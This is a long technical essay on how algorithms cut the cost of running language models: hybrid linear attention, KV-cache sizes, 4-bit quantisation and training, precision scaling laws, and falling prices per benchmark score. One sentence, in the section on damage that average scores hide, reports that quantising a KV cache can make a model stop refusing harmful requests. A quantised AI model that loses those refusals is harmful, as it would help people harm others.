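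The evidence on quality is weaker than the evidence on cost. V4-Pro scored higher than Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on academic tests with a million tokens of context, and the V4.1-Flash base model roughly matches the V4-Pro base model with a quarter as many active parameters. But DeepSeek also changed the training data and other parts of the architecture. These results show that a strong model can use sparse attention, but not how well the same model would have done with full attention.

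### Replacing the cache with a fixed-size memory

Linear attention removes the growing cache. Without the softmax, a token's output is the sum of (q · k) × v over all earlier tokens. This sum equals S × q, where S is the sum of the tables v × kᵀ for those tokens. The program keeps only S and adds one table to it for each new token, so the memory it uses and the arithmetic per token stay constant however long the text becomes.

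The price is that S has a limited capacity. With keys and values of 128 numbers, it contains 16,384 numbers per head, as many as an ordinary cache uses for 64 tokens. Later tokens blur what earlier ones stored. Newer versions use the delta rule,

S_new = S + β × (v − S × k) × kᵀ,

which computes what S currently gives for the key k and corrects it towards the new value v, with β between 0 and 1 setting the size of the correction. Moonshot AI's version, Kimi Delta Attention, also shrinks old content before each update, at a separate learned rate for each of the key's numbers.

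Even so, retrieving exact details from long texts remains the main weakness of purely linear designs. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Kimi Linear*, therefore repeated a pattern of three linear layers and one layer of full latent attention throughout the model. In small trial runs, this 3:1 ratio gave a validation perplexity of 5.65, compared with 5.77 for latent attention alone and 5.82 for a 15:1 ratio.

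The main experiment in *Kimi Linear* compares a hybrid with a model that has latent attention in every layer. The comparison is unusually well controlled because both models have 48 billion parameters and were trained on the same 1.4 trillion tokens with the same recipe. The paper reports the following results.

| Test | Latent attention in every layer | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro, short texts | 47.2 | 51.0 |
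| RULER, 128,000 tokens | 81.3 | 84.3 |
| LongBench v2 | 36.1 | 35.0 |
| Frames | 60.5 | 58.8 |
| Average of the long-context tests | 52.2 | 54.5 |

The hybrid did better in most comparisons, but slightly worse on two of the long-context tests. It read prompts of 4,000 to 16,000 tokens at about the same speed as the other model, but was 2.3 times faster at 512,000 tokens and 2.9 times at a million. For generation, *Kimi Linear* reports a speed-up of about 4× at 128,000 tokens and about 6× at a million. The cache is at most 75% smaller, which would explain a 4× speed-up. The further gain is possible because a smaller cache lets the chips serve more requests together.

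Moonshot AI then used the design at a much larger scale in Kimi K3, released in July 2026, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, 69 linear layers, 24 latent-attention layers and a context of a million tokens. LMSYS credits the hybrid design with making that context practical. When eight chips share the work, each stores about 54 MB per request for the linear layers, whatever the length of the text, and 27 KB per token for the latent layers. If the 69 linear layers had used latent attention of the same size, they would have added about 78 KB per token. By this calculation, the hybrid uses more memory than an all-latent design on texts of fewer than about 700 tokens, but saves close to 78 GB on each chip at a million tokens.

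Linear attention also makes it harder to reuse shared text. The program overwrites S at every token and can't reverse the updates, so it can't recover the memory from an earlier point. SGLang, the serving program that LMSYS describes, saves copies of S at intervals and recomputes from the nearest one.

### Why the saving depends on the length of the text

The models above need very different amounts of memory for a long text. The last column of this table is calculated by simple multiplication, and some of these models don't accept a million tokens.

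| Model | Attention design | Growing cache per token | Cache for a million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | Full, 64 key-value heads | 2,621 KB | 2.6 TB |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Grouped-query | 516 KB | 516 GB |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | Grouped-query | 327 KB | 327 GB |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Latent | 70 KB | 70 GB |
| Kimi K3 | Linear and latent | 27 KB | 27 GB |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Compressed and sparse | About 3.6 KB | About 3.6 GB |
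| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | The same, shared across layers | 0.89 KB | 0.89 GB |

Shrinking a model's cache cuts the cost of running it by a smaller factor, because the model also uses its parameters for every token. Suppose the model in the worked example has 70 billion parameters, which take 140 billion FLOP per token at any context length. Full attention adds 2.6 million FLOP for each earlier token. Now suppose a new design cuts the arithmetic of attention tenfold and changes nothing else.

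| Tokens of context | Attention's share of the FLOP before | Compute multiplier for the next token |
|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 7% | 1.07× |
| 131,072 | 71% | 2.8× |
| 1,000,000 | 95% | 6.9× |

The same invention can bring a gain of 7% or almost sevenfold, depending on context length, so any single compute multiplier for it would be arbitrary. A forecaster needs the multiplier as a function of context length and an estimate of how long the texts will be. Sharing keys and values between heads complicates the estimate further, because it reduces memory traffic but barely changes the FLOP that attention requires.

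Most pretraining uses short texts, so these designs help little there. Zhang and colleagues pretrained on passages of 4,096 tokens, where attention is a small part of the computation. The halving time of about 8 months that Ho and colleagues estimated therefore reflects almost none of the gain from these designs, just as it reflects almost none of the gain from FlashAttention.

Calculating a halving time also requires a starting price. With the full attention of the worked example, a single user's million-token text would fill the memory of more than 30 A100s, and no company would have offered that as an ordinary service. When a cheaper design first makes such a task practical, there is no earlier price to compare it with. If benchmarks require long texts, their scores can reflect the change, but as a new capability rather than a fall in the cost of an old one.

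These designs are also becoming more valuable as people use models differently. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* describes a shift towards agents that work on long tasks and read far more text than they write. In the invented example, moving from 4,096 to 131,072 tokens of context raises the multiplier from 1.07× to 2.8× with no change to the algorithm.

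## How much does quantisation save, and where does it stop?

Quantisation represents each number with fewer bits, whereas grouped-query, latent and linear attention reduce how many numbers a model stores and reads for a long text. Developers apply quantisation to a model's parameters, its KV cache and the arithmetic of training. So far it has reduced memory use much more than training time.

### Number formats and shared scales

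A floating-point number has a sign, an exponent that sets its rough size as a power of two, and a mantissa that holds its digits. The standard 32-bit format has 8 exponent bits and 23 mantissa bits. BF16, the usual 16-bit format for language models, keeps the 8 exponent bits but only 7 mantissa bits, so it covers the same range with two or three significant digits. An 8-bit format called E4M3 has 4 exponent bits and 3 mantissa bits. The 4-bit format E2M1 has 2 exponent bits and 1 mantissa bit, so it can represent only 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4, 6 and their negatives.

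Many parameters are far smaller than 0.5, and some activations (the numbers a model computes while it processes text) are far larger than 6. The program therefore divides each block of numbers by a shared scale factor, rounds the results to the nearest available values and stores the scale with them. Nvidia's *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) describes the two main 4-bit formats. MXFP4 has one 8-bit scale for every 32 numbers, and the scale must be a power of two. NVFP4 has one scale for every 16 numbers and stores it in E4M3, which allows a closer fit. It also uses a single 32-bit scale for the whole table.

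Suppose a block contains 0.15, −0.36, 0.9 and 2.25. To map the largest number to 6, the scale has to be 2.25 / 6 = 0.375, which E4M3 can represent exactly. The next power of two up is 0.5.

| Original | Divided by 0.375 | Rounded | Restored | Restored with a scale of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1875 | 0.25 |
| −0.36 | −0.96 | −1 | −0.375 | −0.25 |
| 0.9 | 2.4 | 2 | 0.75 | 1 |
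| 2.25 | 6 | 6 | 2.25 | 2 |

If the last number were 22.5, the scale would be 3.75 and the other three numbers would all round to zero. An outlier like this reduces the precision of every number that shares its scale, so smaller blocks limit the harm. A Hadamard transform also helps by multiplying short runs of numbers by a table of plus and minus ones, which spreads an outlier over its neighbours. If the program transforms both matrices in a multiplication, the product stays the same because the transforms cancel.

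The scales also take up memory. Sixteen NVFP4 values need 64 bits plus 8 for their scale, or 4.5 bits each. A model limited entirely by memory reads can therefore run at most 16 / 4.5 = 3.6 times faster than at 16 bits. Whole models save less, because developers keep the most sensitive parts at higher precision. *Nemotron 3 Nano Omni* (2026) reports that the 4-bit version of an Nvidia model takes up 20.9 GB instead of 61.5 GB, a factor of 2.9, with a median accuracy drop of less than 1%.

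### Rounding a finished model

Post-training quantisation converts a trained model to lower precision, usually with a small sample of text for calibration. Three influential methods date from 2022 and 2023. GPTQ rounds parameters a few at a time and adjusts the remaining ones to compensate for the error. AWQ protects the parameters that multiply the largest activations. SmoothQuant, as *Attn-QAT* (2026) explains, reduces outliers in the activations by moving some of their scale into the parameters. For example, if an activation is often near 100 and its parameter is 0.02, dividing the activation by 10 and multiplying the parameter by 10 gives values of about 10 and 0.2. The product is unchanged, and the activation is no longer an outlier.

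GPTQ and AWQ are still in use. *QUASAR* (2026) compares 4-bit versions of Alibaba's Qwen3.5-4B that various groups made with GPTQ, AWQ, NVFP4 and the formats of llama.cpp, a program for running models on personal computers. According to *QATFactory* (2026), one llama.cpp format, Q4_K, divides each block of 256 parameters into eight sub-blocks, each with its own scale and offset. Q4_K also uses 4.5 bits per parameter when the scales and offsets are counted.

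Developers now choose a precision for each part of a large model. Nvidia's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a mixture-of-experts model with 550 billion parameters. Its 4-bit version uses NVFP4 for most experts, 8 bits for the experts that every token uses, and BF16 for the attention parameters, for an average of 5.03 bits per parameter. Nvidia tested averages from 4.85 to 7.19 bits, and most scores hardly changed. The exception was a test of reasoning over long texts, where the score rose from 62.3 at 4.85 bits to 64.7 at 5.03 bits and then levelled off.

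### Training a model to tolerate rounding

Quantisation-aware training rounds a model's parameters before each forward pass, so the model learns to work with low-precision values. The updates are applied to a high-precision copy of the parameters, because most are too small to move a parameter from one 4-bit value to the next and would otherwise be lost.

Quantisation-aware training reduces the cost of running the finished model, but not the cost of training it. For example, *DeepSeek-V4* describes a late stage of training that rounds the experts' parameters to 4 bits, then converts them back to 8 bits, so the calculation still runs at 8 bits.

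Several leading open models now come in 4-bit form. *Transforms for LLM Quantization* (2026) lists OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek's 4-bit release. All three keep other parts at 8 or 16 bits and store only their experts in 4 bits, because experts take up most of the memory and contain few outliers. Four-bit storage doesn't necessarily mean 4-bit arithmetic. *VR-SparseQuant* (2026) notes that DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash combines 4-bit expert parameters with 8-bit activations.

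### Training in 8 and 4 bits

Low-precision training does the matrix multiplications in fewer bits, which can reduce the cost of training as well as inference. Eight-bit multiplication is up to twice as fast as 16-bit. In 2024, DeepSeek showed that 8-bit training works for a leading model by using it to train DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, on 14.8 trillion tokens. In tests on smaller models, the loss was within 0.25% of that from 16-bit (BF16) training, according to DeepSeek's technical report.

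Four-bit training is harder, mainly because of the backward pass. In *Pretraining large language models with MXFP4 on Native FP4 Hardware*, Cim, Arora and colleagues (2026) moved one type of multiplication at a time from 8 to 4 bits while training Llama 3.1-8B. With only the forward pass in 4 bits, the model needed 8–9% more tokens to reach a fixed quality target. When the parameter updates were also calculated in 4 bits, it needed 26–27% more. A Hadamard transform brought the figure back to 8–9%.

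Most recipes also use stochastic rounding for the gradients, the numbers that determine how each parameter changes. It rounds 2.4 to 2 with 60% probability and to 3 with 40% probability, so the errors cancel on average. Nvidia's 2025 recipe combines this with randomised Hadamard transforms and keeps about 15% of the layers at higher precision. But training did not converge when Cim and colleagues tried stochastic rounding or randomised transforms with all the multiplications in 4 bits, so a recipe that works for one model and chip may fail on another.

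Short experiments can't settle which 4-bit training recipe is best. *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues, 2026) found that the ranking of recipes kept changing until well past 150 billion tokens, and that weaker recipes often looked better at first. Its 8-billion-parameter model diverged after more than 300 billion tokens when every layer was in 4 bits.

*Training an MoE LLM in MXFP4* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses another problem, in which a parameter near a rounding boundary keeps jumping between two 4-bit values while its high-precision copy barely moves. Periodically resetting such parameters to the rounded value halved the remaining loss gap. The chips used only simulated 4-bit arithmetic, so the experiment couldn't show a speed-up. *Dory1.0-4B* (2026) does report a speed-up, for a small model that spent three quarters of its training in NVFP4.

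| Source | Model size | Tokens | Format | Loss gap | Measured speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 report | 671 billion | 14.8 trillion | FP8 | Under 0.25% against BF16, in smaller models | – |
| *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* | 12 billion | 10 trillion | NVFP4 | Under 1% against FP8, rising to just over 1.5% | – |
| *Nemotron 3 Ultra* | 550 billion | 20 trillion | NVFP4 | Under 0.4% against short BF16 runs | – |
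| Agrusa and colleagues | 8 billion | 1 trillion | NVFP4 | Under 1.2% against BF16 | – |
| Agrusa and colleagues | 30 billion | 1 trillion | NVFP4 | Under 0.81% against BF16 | – |
| Wang and colleagues | 20 billion | 2.1 billion | MXFP4 | 0.2% against BF16 | None (simulated) |
| Cim and colleagues | 8 billion | 8–9% more than FP8 | MXFP4 | None, same target | 9–10% over FP8 |
| *Dory1.0-4B* | 4 billion | 4.5 trillion | NVFP4 | – | About 20% over BF16 |

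The measured gap for Nemotron 3 Ultra may be slightly too low. Nvidia switched copies of the 4-bit model to BF16 at three points and trained each for another 74 billion tokens, rather than training a second 550-billion-parameter model entirely in BF16. Two of the three gaps were still growing at the end. The run also became unstable late in training, but so did a BF16 copy, so 4-bit arithmetic was probably not the cause.

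The measured speed-ups are small compared with what the chips can do. Nvidia's GB200 multiplies 4-bit numbers four times as fast as BF16 numbers. If the multiplications in the *Dory1.0-4B* run had sped up by the full factor of four, a 20% gain in overall speed would mean that they originally took only 22% of the running time. They probably took a larger share and sped up less, because the program also has to compute scales, apply transforms and round. *Quartet II* (2026) reports that most of the time-consuming rounding steps are in the backward pass, and that the forward pass alone comes much closer to the chip's full speed-up.

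A 20% speed-up saves nothing at equal loss if it leaves the loss 1% too high. On the scaling curve that Kaplan and colleagues fitted, a model needs about 22% more compute to close a 1% gap and about 8% more to close a 0.4% gap. The results of Wang and colleagues roughly agree. With a 0.2% gap, their model needed 5% more steps to reach the target, while the curve predicts 4%.

The gap in loss may overstate the harm, however. The 4-bit version of Nvidia's 12-billion-parameter model scored 62.58% on MMLU-Pro, compared with 62.62% for the 8-bit version, though it averaged 56.7 on coding, compared with 59.5. With a later model, Nvidia tried switching from 4 to 8 bits shortly before the final phase of training. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) reports that this lowered the loss but did not improve task scores, so Nvidia kept 4 bits to the end.

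### Quantised KV caches

In the earlier example with 8 key-value heads, the cache for a text of 131,072 tokens took up 43 GB at 16 bits. At 8 bits it takes up 21 GB, and at 4 bits about 11 GB, or 12 GB with the NVFP4 scales. An A100 could read the 12 GB cache in about 6 milliseconds, compared with 21 for the 16-bit cache.

An 8-bit cache is now a standard option, and *UltraQuant* (2026) describes it as nearly lossless. *Why Gated DeltaNet Survives 4-Bit Quantization* (2026) found that 4-bit quantisation left task scores unchanged but raised perplexity on 32,000-token texts by 0.13, or by 0.41 when the model's parameters were also in 4 bits. Calibrating the scales removed most of the 0.41 increase.

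At 4 bits, the result depends heavily on the implementation. *BitDecoding-FP4* (2026) describes a 4-bit method that shrank a 200,000-token cache from 71.9 to 20.3 GiB with accuracy close to BF16. An existing method with the same number format lost up to 8.5 points on average and became much worse at finding details in long texts. *Fast 4-bit KV-Cache Decoding on Hopper GPUs Without FP4 Hardware* (2026) reports that the serving program vLLM's default NVFP4 settings raised perplexity by 2.6% for Llama-3.1-8B but from 6.27 to 1,542 for a Qwen2.5 model. Even an 8-bit cache raised the Qwen2.5 model's perplexity to 231. The paper's own 4-bit recipe showed no measurable loss, so the failure came more from how the numbers were scaled than from using 4 bits.

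Developers have been cautious about 4-bit caches for this reason. According to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, DeepSeek trained the model to tolerate one but left the cache for the most recent tokens in 8 bits because it was more sensitive. Nvidia compared both precisions for a 4-bit model in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026). The median benchmark score was 99.36% of the reference with a 4-bit cache and 99.52% with an 8-bit one. Nvidia nevertheless released the model with the 8-bit cache, which ran more efficiently on existing software.

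Quantising the fixed-size memory of linear-attention designs takes more care than quantising a KV cache, because the program rewrites this memory at every token and rounding errors can build up. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* reports a test on the earlier Super model, which uses a related design called Mamba. Storing the memory in 8-bit floating point with ordinary rounding lowered accuracy by 4.7% and made answers 25% longer. Storing it in 8-bit integers with stochastic rounding did not lower accuracy and made answers about 1% longer.

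### Scaling laws for precision

Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, trained 465 small models at precisions from 3 to 16 bits to find out how loss depends on the number of bits. They found that training in low precision has about the same effect as training a smaller model. If the parameters, activations and attention cache all have P bits, the number of effective parameters is

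N_eff = N × (1 − e^(−P/γ))³,

where γ measures how sensitive the model is to rounding. The power of three comes from multiplying one factor for each of the quantised parts. N_eff then replaces N in the loss formula by Hoffmann and colleagues.

Kumar and colleagues also assume that training compute is proportional to N × D × P, because halving the bits can double the speed. The best precision is then the value of P that maximises effective parameters per bit, which is proportional to (1 − e^(−P/γ))³ / P. They put it at 7 to 8 bits, whatever the compute budget. The following table illustrates this with γ = 3.9, which places the optimum in that range.

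| Bits | Effective share of the parameters | Effective parameters for the same cost (16 bits = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 95% | 1.0 |
| 8 | 66% | 1.4 |
| 4 | 26% | 1.1 |
| 2 | 6% | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1% | 0.2 |

At 4 bits, a model would need about four times as many parameters to compensate for the rounding, and the extra parameters would use up most of the gain from lower-precision arithmetic. Below 4 bits, the number of extra parameters needed grows faster than the saving.

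Later 4-bit results are better than this. Combining these figures with the constants from Hoffmann and colleagues, I estimate that a 12-billion-parameter model trained on 10 trillion tokens would have a loss about 3% higher at 4 bits than at 8.

Nvidia measured a gap of under 1% for most of such a run and just over 1.5% at the end. Kumar and colleagues had warned that their fitted values came from small models with integer formats and might not carry over. They also used one scale for a whole table or channel, whereas Nvidia used one for each small block and kept attention and some layers at higher precision.

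It is less clear whether the penalty shrinks as models grow. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) reports a penalty of just under 1% for a small model and under 0.6% for a larger one. *Rethinking Shrinkage Bias in LLM FP4 Pretraining* (2026) finds that the penalty fell with compute in models of up to 324 million parameters. But in its longer runs, the penalty was 1.0% for a dense model with 1.5 billion parameters, 1.8% for a mixture-of-experts model with 7.9 billion and 1.4% for one with 124 billion.

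For models quantised after training, Kumar and colleagues found that the added loss is roughly proportional to

(D/N)^g × e^(−P/γ′),

where g and γ′ are fitted constants. The damage grows quickly as bits are removed, and it also grows with the number of training tokens per parameter. Their explanation is that a model trained on more data packs more information into each parameter, so rounding destroys more of it. Chinchilla had 20 tokens per parameter, while Llama-3-8B had about 2,000. If g were 0.5 (an invented value), that hundredfold difference would make the damage ten times larger.

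Beyond some point, more training data makes the quantised model worse, even though the original keeps improving. At 8 bits, this would take an unrealistic amount of data. For models trained on well over 1,000 tokens per parameter, the effect becomes noticeable at around 5 bits and dominates below that. Ouyang and colleagues, whose work *How Numerical Precision Affects Arithmetical Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs* (2024) summarises, also found that quantisation degrades fully trained models more than undertrained ones.

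This may partly explain why very large mixture-of-experts models work so well at 4 bits. Nemotron 3 Ultra, for example, had only about 36 training tokens per stored parameter. Models trained in low precision also degrade less when quantised further, which is a reason to use quantisation-aware training for small models trained on a lot of data.

### Damage that average scores hide

*Quantization Hurts Reasoning?* (2025) found that reasoning models lost no accuracy with 8-bit parameters and activations, and at most about 1% when either the parameters or the KV cache had 4 bits. The losses were this small even though these models write thousands of tokens before they answer, which gives small errors more opportunity to accumulate.

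More aggressive quantisation makes models reason for longer and less accurately. In *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026), one model wrote 32% more tokens with 3-bit parameters than in BF16. Going from 4 to 3 bits makes each token at most 1.33 times faster to produce, so an answer 32% longer would cancel nearly all of that gain. Across 28 combinations of model and method, those that lost the most accuracy also tended to write the longest answers. Speed per token is therefore a poor measure of what quantisation saves on these models.

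Averages can also hide losses on particular tasks. The 4-bit version of Nemotron 3 Ultra matched the BF16 version on science questions and long texts, but its score fell from 56.4 to 53.9 on terminal tasks and from 44.4 to 41.4 on web research. Nvidia ran the two versions on different releases of the serving software, which could explain some of the difference. Quantisation can also change safety behaviour. *Fast 4-bit KV-Cache Decoding on Hopper GPUs Without FP4 Hardware* cites evidence that quantising the cache can make a model stop refusing harmful requests while its perplexity stays almost the same.

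### How many halvings remain

Going from 16 bits to 4 cuts the size of each number by a factor of 4. Going from 4 bits to 1 would cut it by at most another factor of 4, and any further reduction would require removing parameters. Storing scales alongside the numbers makes the saving smaller. With one 8-bit scale for every 16 values, NVFP4 uses 4.5 bits per value and 1-bit numbers would use 1.5, which is a third as many.

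Quality falls steeply before that point. *Efficient Quantization of Mixture-of-Experts with Theoretical Generalization Guarantees* (2026) quantised the experts of Mixtral 8x7B, an older open model, after training. In the mixed versions, the more sensitive experts get more bits.

| Average bits per expert parameter | Memory | Average score on eight tests |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 96.8 GB | 72.7 |
| 3, uniform | 19.3 GB | 70.9 |
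| 2.5, mixed | 16.1 GB | 68.4 |
| 2, mixed | 13.1 GB | 62.6 |
| 2, uniform | 13.1 GB | 58.7 |
| 1.75, mixed | 11.7 GB | 59.0 |

Going from 16 to 3 bits saves 77.5 GB and lowers the score by about 2 points. Going from 3 to 2 bits saves only another 6.2 GB and lowers the score by at least 8 more points.

Larger models and better methods can lower the limit. *GSQ* (2026) reduced most experts of Kimi-K2.5, which has a trillion parameters, from 4 to 2 bits. Scores on mathematics and coding held up, but the model did worse on PhD-level science questions and was more sensitive on the longest texts. Kumar and colleagues cite models trained from the start with parameters limited to −1, 0 or 1 (about 1.58 bits each). These models needed changes to the architecture and training schedule, and their activations used more bits than their parameters.

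Much of the gain in speed also depends on chips built for the format. Nvidia's Blackwell chips process 6-bit numbers no faster than 8-bit ones, but they process 4-bit numbers two or three times faster than 8-bit ones, depending on the chip. The older H100 has no 4-bit arithmetic, so it has to convert 4-bit parameters to 16 bits before multiplying. Nvidia still found the 4-bit version of Nemotron 3 Ultra at least as fast as an 8-bit version on eight H100s, because it left about 40 GiB per chip for caches and other data instead of 10. Quantisation therefore saves memory on old chips too, but faster arithmetic requires new hardware, and a forecast of chip speeds may already include that speedup. Blackwell doesn't support formats below 4 bits, so 2-bit parameters would save memory there without speeding up multiplication.

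## How fast is the price of a fixed level of performance falling, and how much of that is algorithms?

Faster kernels, smaller KV caches and quantisation all make a model cheaper to run, and some of the saving reaches users as lower prices. The price per token shows only part of the effect, because a token from a newer model is usually more useful. Researchers therefore also track the price of a fixed score, which is the lowest price at a given date for a model that reaches that score on a benchmark.

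*The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), a report for Epoch AI, measures how fast the price of a fixed level of performance is falling on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. Since 2023 that price has fallen by about 47% a quarter, or a factor of about 13 a year. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) summarises the report and gives separate rates for different tests and ages.

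| Series | Fall per quarter | Factor per year |
|---|---|---|
| All five benchmarks | 47% | 13× |
| Games | 39–43% | 7–10× |
| Mathematics | 50–52% | 16–19× |
| A score that a model has just reached for the first time | 66% | 75× |
| The same score two years later | 32% | 4.7× |

Roodman and Bye suggest that a company can briefly charge a premium for a new capability, until competitors catch up. They say prices later fall half as fast, but on a logarithmic scale the later rate is closer to a third of the earlier one (0.39 a quarter against 1.08). The slowdown is pronounced in only three of the five benchmarks, according to Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless*. Where the slowdown occurs, a forecaster who applies 13× a year to a score that models reached long ago will overestimate the price drop.

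The individual series are also uneven. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, the price barely moved between 2025 and 2026, then dropped steeply in mid-2026 (Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* and TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast*, 2026). The price of scoring 81.25% on GPQA Diamond fell in steps with plateaus between them, while prices for chess puzzles and a mock AIME mathematics contest fell more steadily. Some of this unevenness comes from the method, because the lowest price can change only when a company releases a model or changes a price. A plateau therefore doesn't mean that research has stopped.

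In single examples, the price can fall faster than average. A model in OpenAI's o3 series, released in January 2025, scored 75% on GPQA Diamond for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for $0.0004 a question, a 725-fold fall, or about 80-fold a year. OpenAI's own comparison, reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI goes full China pricing mode with an 80 percent cut*, is closer to the average. A task that cost $1 with the leading models of a year earlier costs about $0.06 with Luna, a 17-fold fall.

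Other studies give very different rates, largely because they measure different things. Epoch AI's *AI inference price trends* found that the price per token of models reaching a given score fell by 9× to 900× a year. Price per token leaves out the number of tokens a model uses, which is large for reasoning models. *Inference costs for hard coding tasks halve* measures the whole cost and finds that it halves about every two months, or falls 64× a year. On a second coding benchmark, three ways of fitting the trend gave halving times from 1.0 to 2.4 months, or falls of about 3,200× to 31× a year.

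At the other extreme, *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) compares token prices within a market tier and finds that they halve every 1.10 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-tier ones, or fall by only 1.9× and 1.6× a year. Most of the 13× therefore seems to come from cheap models becoming more capable, rather than from each tier becoming cheaper.

### Separating margin, hardware and algorithms

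A price can fall because the seller accepts a smaller profit, chips do more per dollar, or the model and its software need less computation. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues tried to separate these causes in *The Price of Progress* (2026). The paper first appeared in November 2025 and comes from the MIT group that ran the experiments on old and new Transformers.

They collected the lowest available token prices from April 2024 to November 2025 and multiplied them by the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark. The largest sample, for GPQA Diamond, contains 93 models. They then fitted

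ln(price) = β₀ + β₁ × ln(score / (1 − score)) + β₂ × t,

where t is time in years. The price of a fixed score falls by a factor of e^(−β₂) a year. The main analysis leaves out any model that was both worse and more expensive than an earlier one.

| Step | GPQA Diamond (90% interval) | Mock AIME (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Open and closed models | 5.3× (2.4–11.5) | 11.7× (5.3–25.9) |
| Open models only | 4.6× (2.2–9.6) | 4.7× (1.9–11.3) |
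| Open models, divided by 1.43 for hardware | 3.2× (1.5–6.8) | 3.3× (1.4–7.9) |

The headline figure of about 3× a year for algorithms comes from the last row. Based on the point estimates, algorithms account for 70% of the fall in price on GPQA Diamond, measured on a logarithmic scale, hardware for 21% and margins for 9%. On the mock AIME, the shares are 48%, 15% and 37%. The intervals for all models and for open models overlap so much that the share for margins is little more than a guess.

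Restricting the sample to open models is meant to remove the effect of changing profit margins. Any company can host an open model, so competition should keep its price near the cost of running it. Sellers of closed models can charge a larger mark-up. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, by Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis, finds that open models cost about 90% less than comparable closed ones.

The method allows for margins on open models but assumes they stayed constant, which may be false. MIRI's *Observations About LLM Inference Pricing* (2025) found that prices for the same model often differ tenfold between providers. Its LessWrong version cites DeepSeek's report of a theoretical profit of 545% over cost, or a price about 6.5 times cost. As a made-up example, if the typical price of open models fell from 3 times cost to 1.5 times cost over the 19 months of the study, that alone would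 lower prices by 1.55× a year, and the estimate for algorithms would drop from 3.2× to 2.1×.

Prices can fall much faster than efficiency improves. On 30 July 2026 OpenAI cut Luna's price by 80%, a factor of 5. ITWeb's *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 costs amid AI price war* reports that recent engineering work cut the cost of serving GPT-5.6 by 20%, a factor of 1.25. OpenAI also credited better routing of requests and less unnecessary context, but didn't say how much these saved. Competition probably explains much of the rest. Prices can also fall below cost for a time, and a reader of Roodman and Bye's article objected that investors are subsidising users.

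The hardware step assumes that providers' costs follow the average trend in chips. Gundlach and colleagues divide by 1.43 because they assume the cost of a fixed amount of computing falls 30% a year. But their source is titled "Performance per dollar improves around 30% each year", and a 30% improvement would make the divisor 1.3 and the result about 3.5×. The trend also may not hold every year. Tom's Hardware notes that computing hardware became much more expensive in 2026.

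A larger problem is that arithmetic per dollar misses improvements in memory and in the links between chips. Epoch AI has built an index of how many requests a chip can serve at once. The Russian-language article *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) reports that, on this index, the total capacity of all AI chips sold grew 4.6× in the year to mid-2026, while their peak 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6×. Capacity per unit of arithmetic therefore rose about 1.8×. If it had risen at the same rate during the price study, hardware would account for 2.5× a year and algorithms for only 1.8×. The estimate for algorithms is probably too low, because the index assumes contexts of 262,000 tokens, and in a test with Kimi K3 the newest chips reached only half their calculated capacity.

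The remainder after both steps counts as algorithmic progress, whatever its cause. It includes better training data, distillation, mixture of experts and better serving software, along with any training aimed at the benchmark itself. Such training seems to matter, because in Epoch AI's data prices fell faster on the tests that had no randomised elements to prevent it.

The result also depends on leaving out uncompetitive models. A later model stays in the sample only if no earlier one was both cheaper and better, which makes a fall in price more likely to appear. With all open models included, the price of a fixed GPQA Diamond score fell only 1.2× a year, and after adjusting for hardware it rose slightly (0.85×). Gundlach and colleagues reply that many developers optimise for speed or other abilities. That is reasonable, but it means the 3× describes the cheapest models for these tests, not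 open models in general. They also cite an energy study that found a 3.1× gain with hardware held constant, but that gain covers 2023 to 2025, so it is closer to 1.8× a year and supports the 3× less than it seems to.

On this evidence, algorithms plausibly contribute 2× to 4× a year. If the two studies are comparable, a 3× contribution would be a little over 40% of Epoch AI's 13× on a logarithmic scale.

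### Distillation into smaller models

The most direct way to cut the price is to get the same answers from fewer parameters. In distillation, a small "student" model learns from the outputs of a large "teacher". If the developer has access to the teacher's probabilities, the student learns to match them for every possible next token. Suppose the next word in the text is "car", and the teacher gave "car" 60%, "vehicle" 30% and "banana" almost nothing. In ordinary training the student would learn only that "car" was correct, but with distillation it also learns that "vehicle" was plausible and "banana" was not. A developer who can see only the teacher's text can train the student on that instead.

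How much of the teacher model's ability survives distillation depends on the task, and the price studies don't isolate distillation's effect. Gundlach and colleagues mention distillation, without testing it, as one possible reason why prices fell 31× a year for the highest range of GPQA Diamond scores and only 1.7× for the lowest. That would make sense, since a strong new model gives every developer a better teacher, but a shrinking premium for new capabilities would produce the same pattern.

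### Speculative decoding

A large model normally reads all its parameters from memory to write one token. Speculative decoding produces several tokens per read. A small model drafts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in a single pass. That pass takes little longer than writing one token because the chip's arithmetic units are mostly idle when the model writes one token at a time.

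The check leaves the large model's output distribution unchanged. The program accepts a drafted token with probability p/q, where p is the large model's probability for that token and q is the draft model's, and always accepts it if p is larger than q. After a rejection, it discards the rest of the draft and picks a replacement from the tokens to which the draft model gave a lower probability than the large model did.

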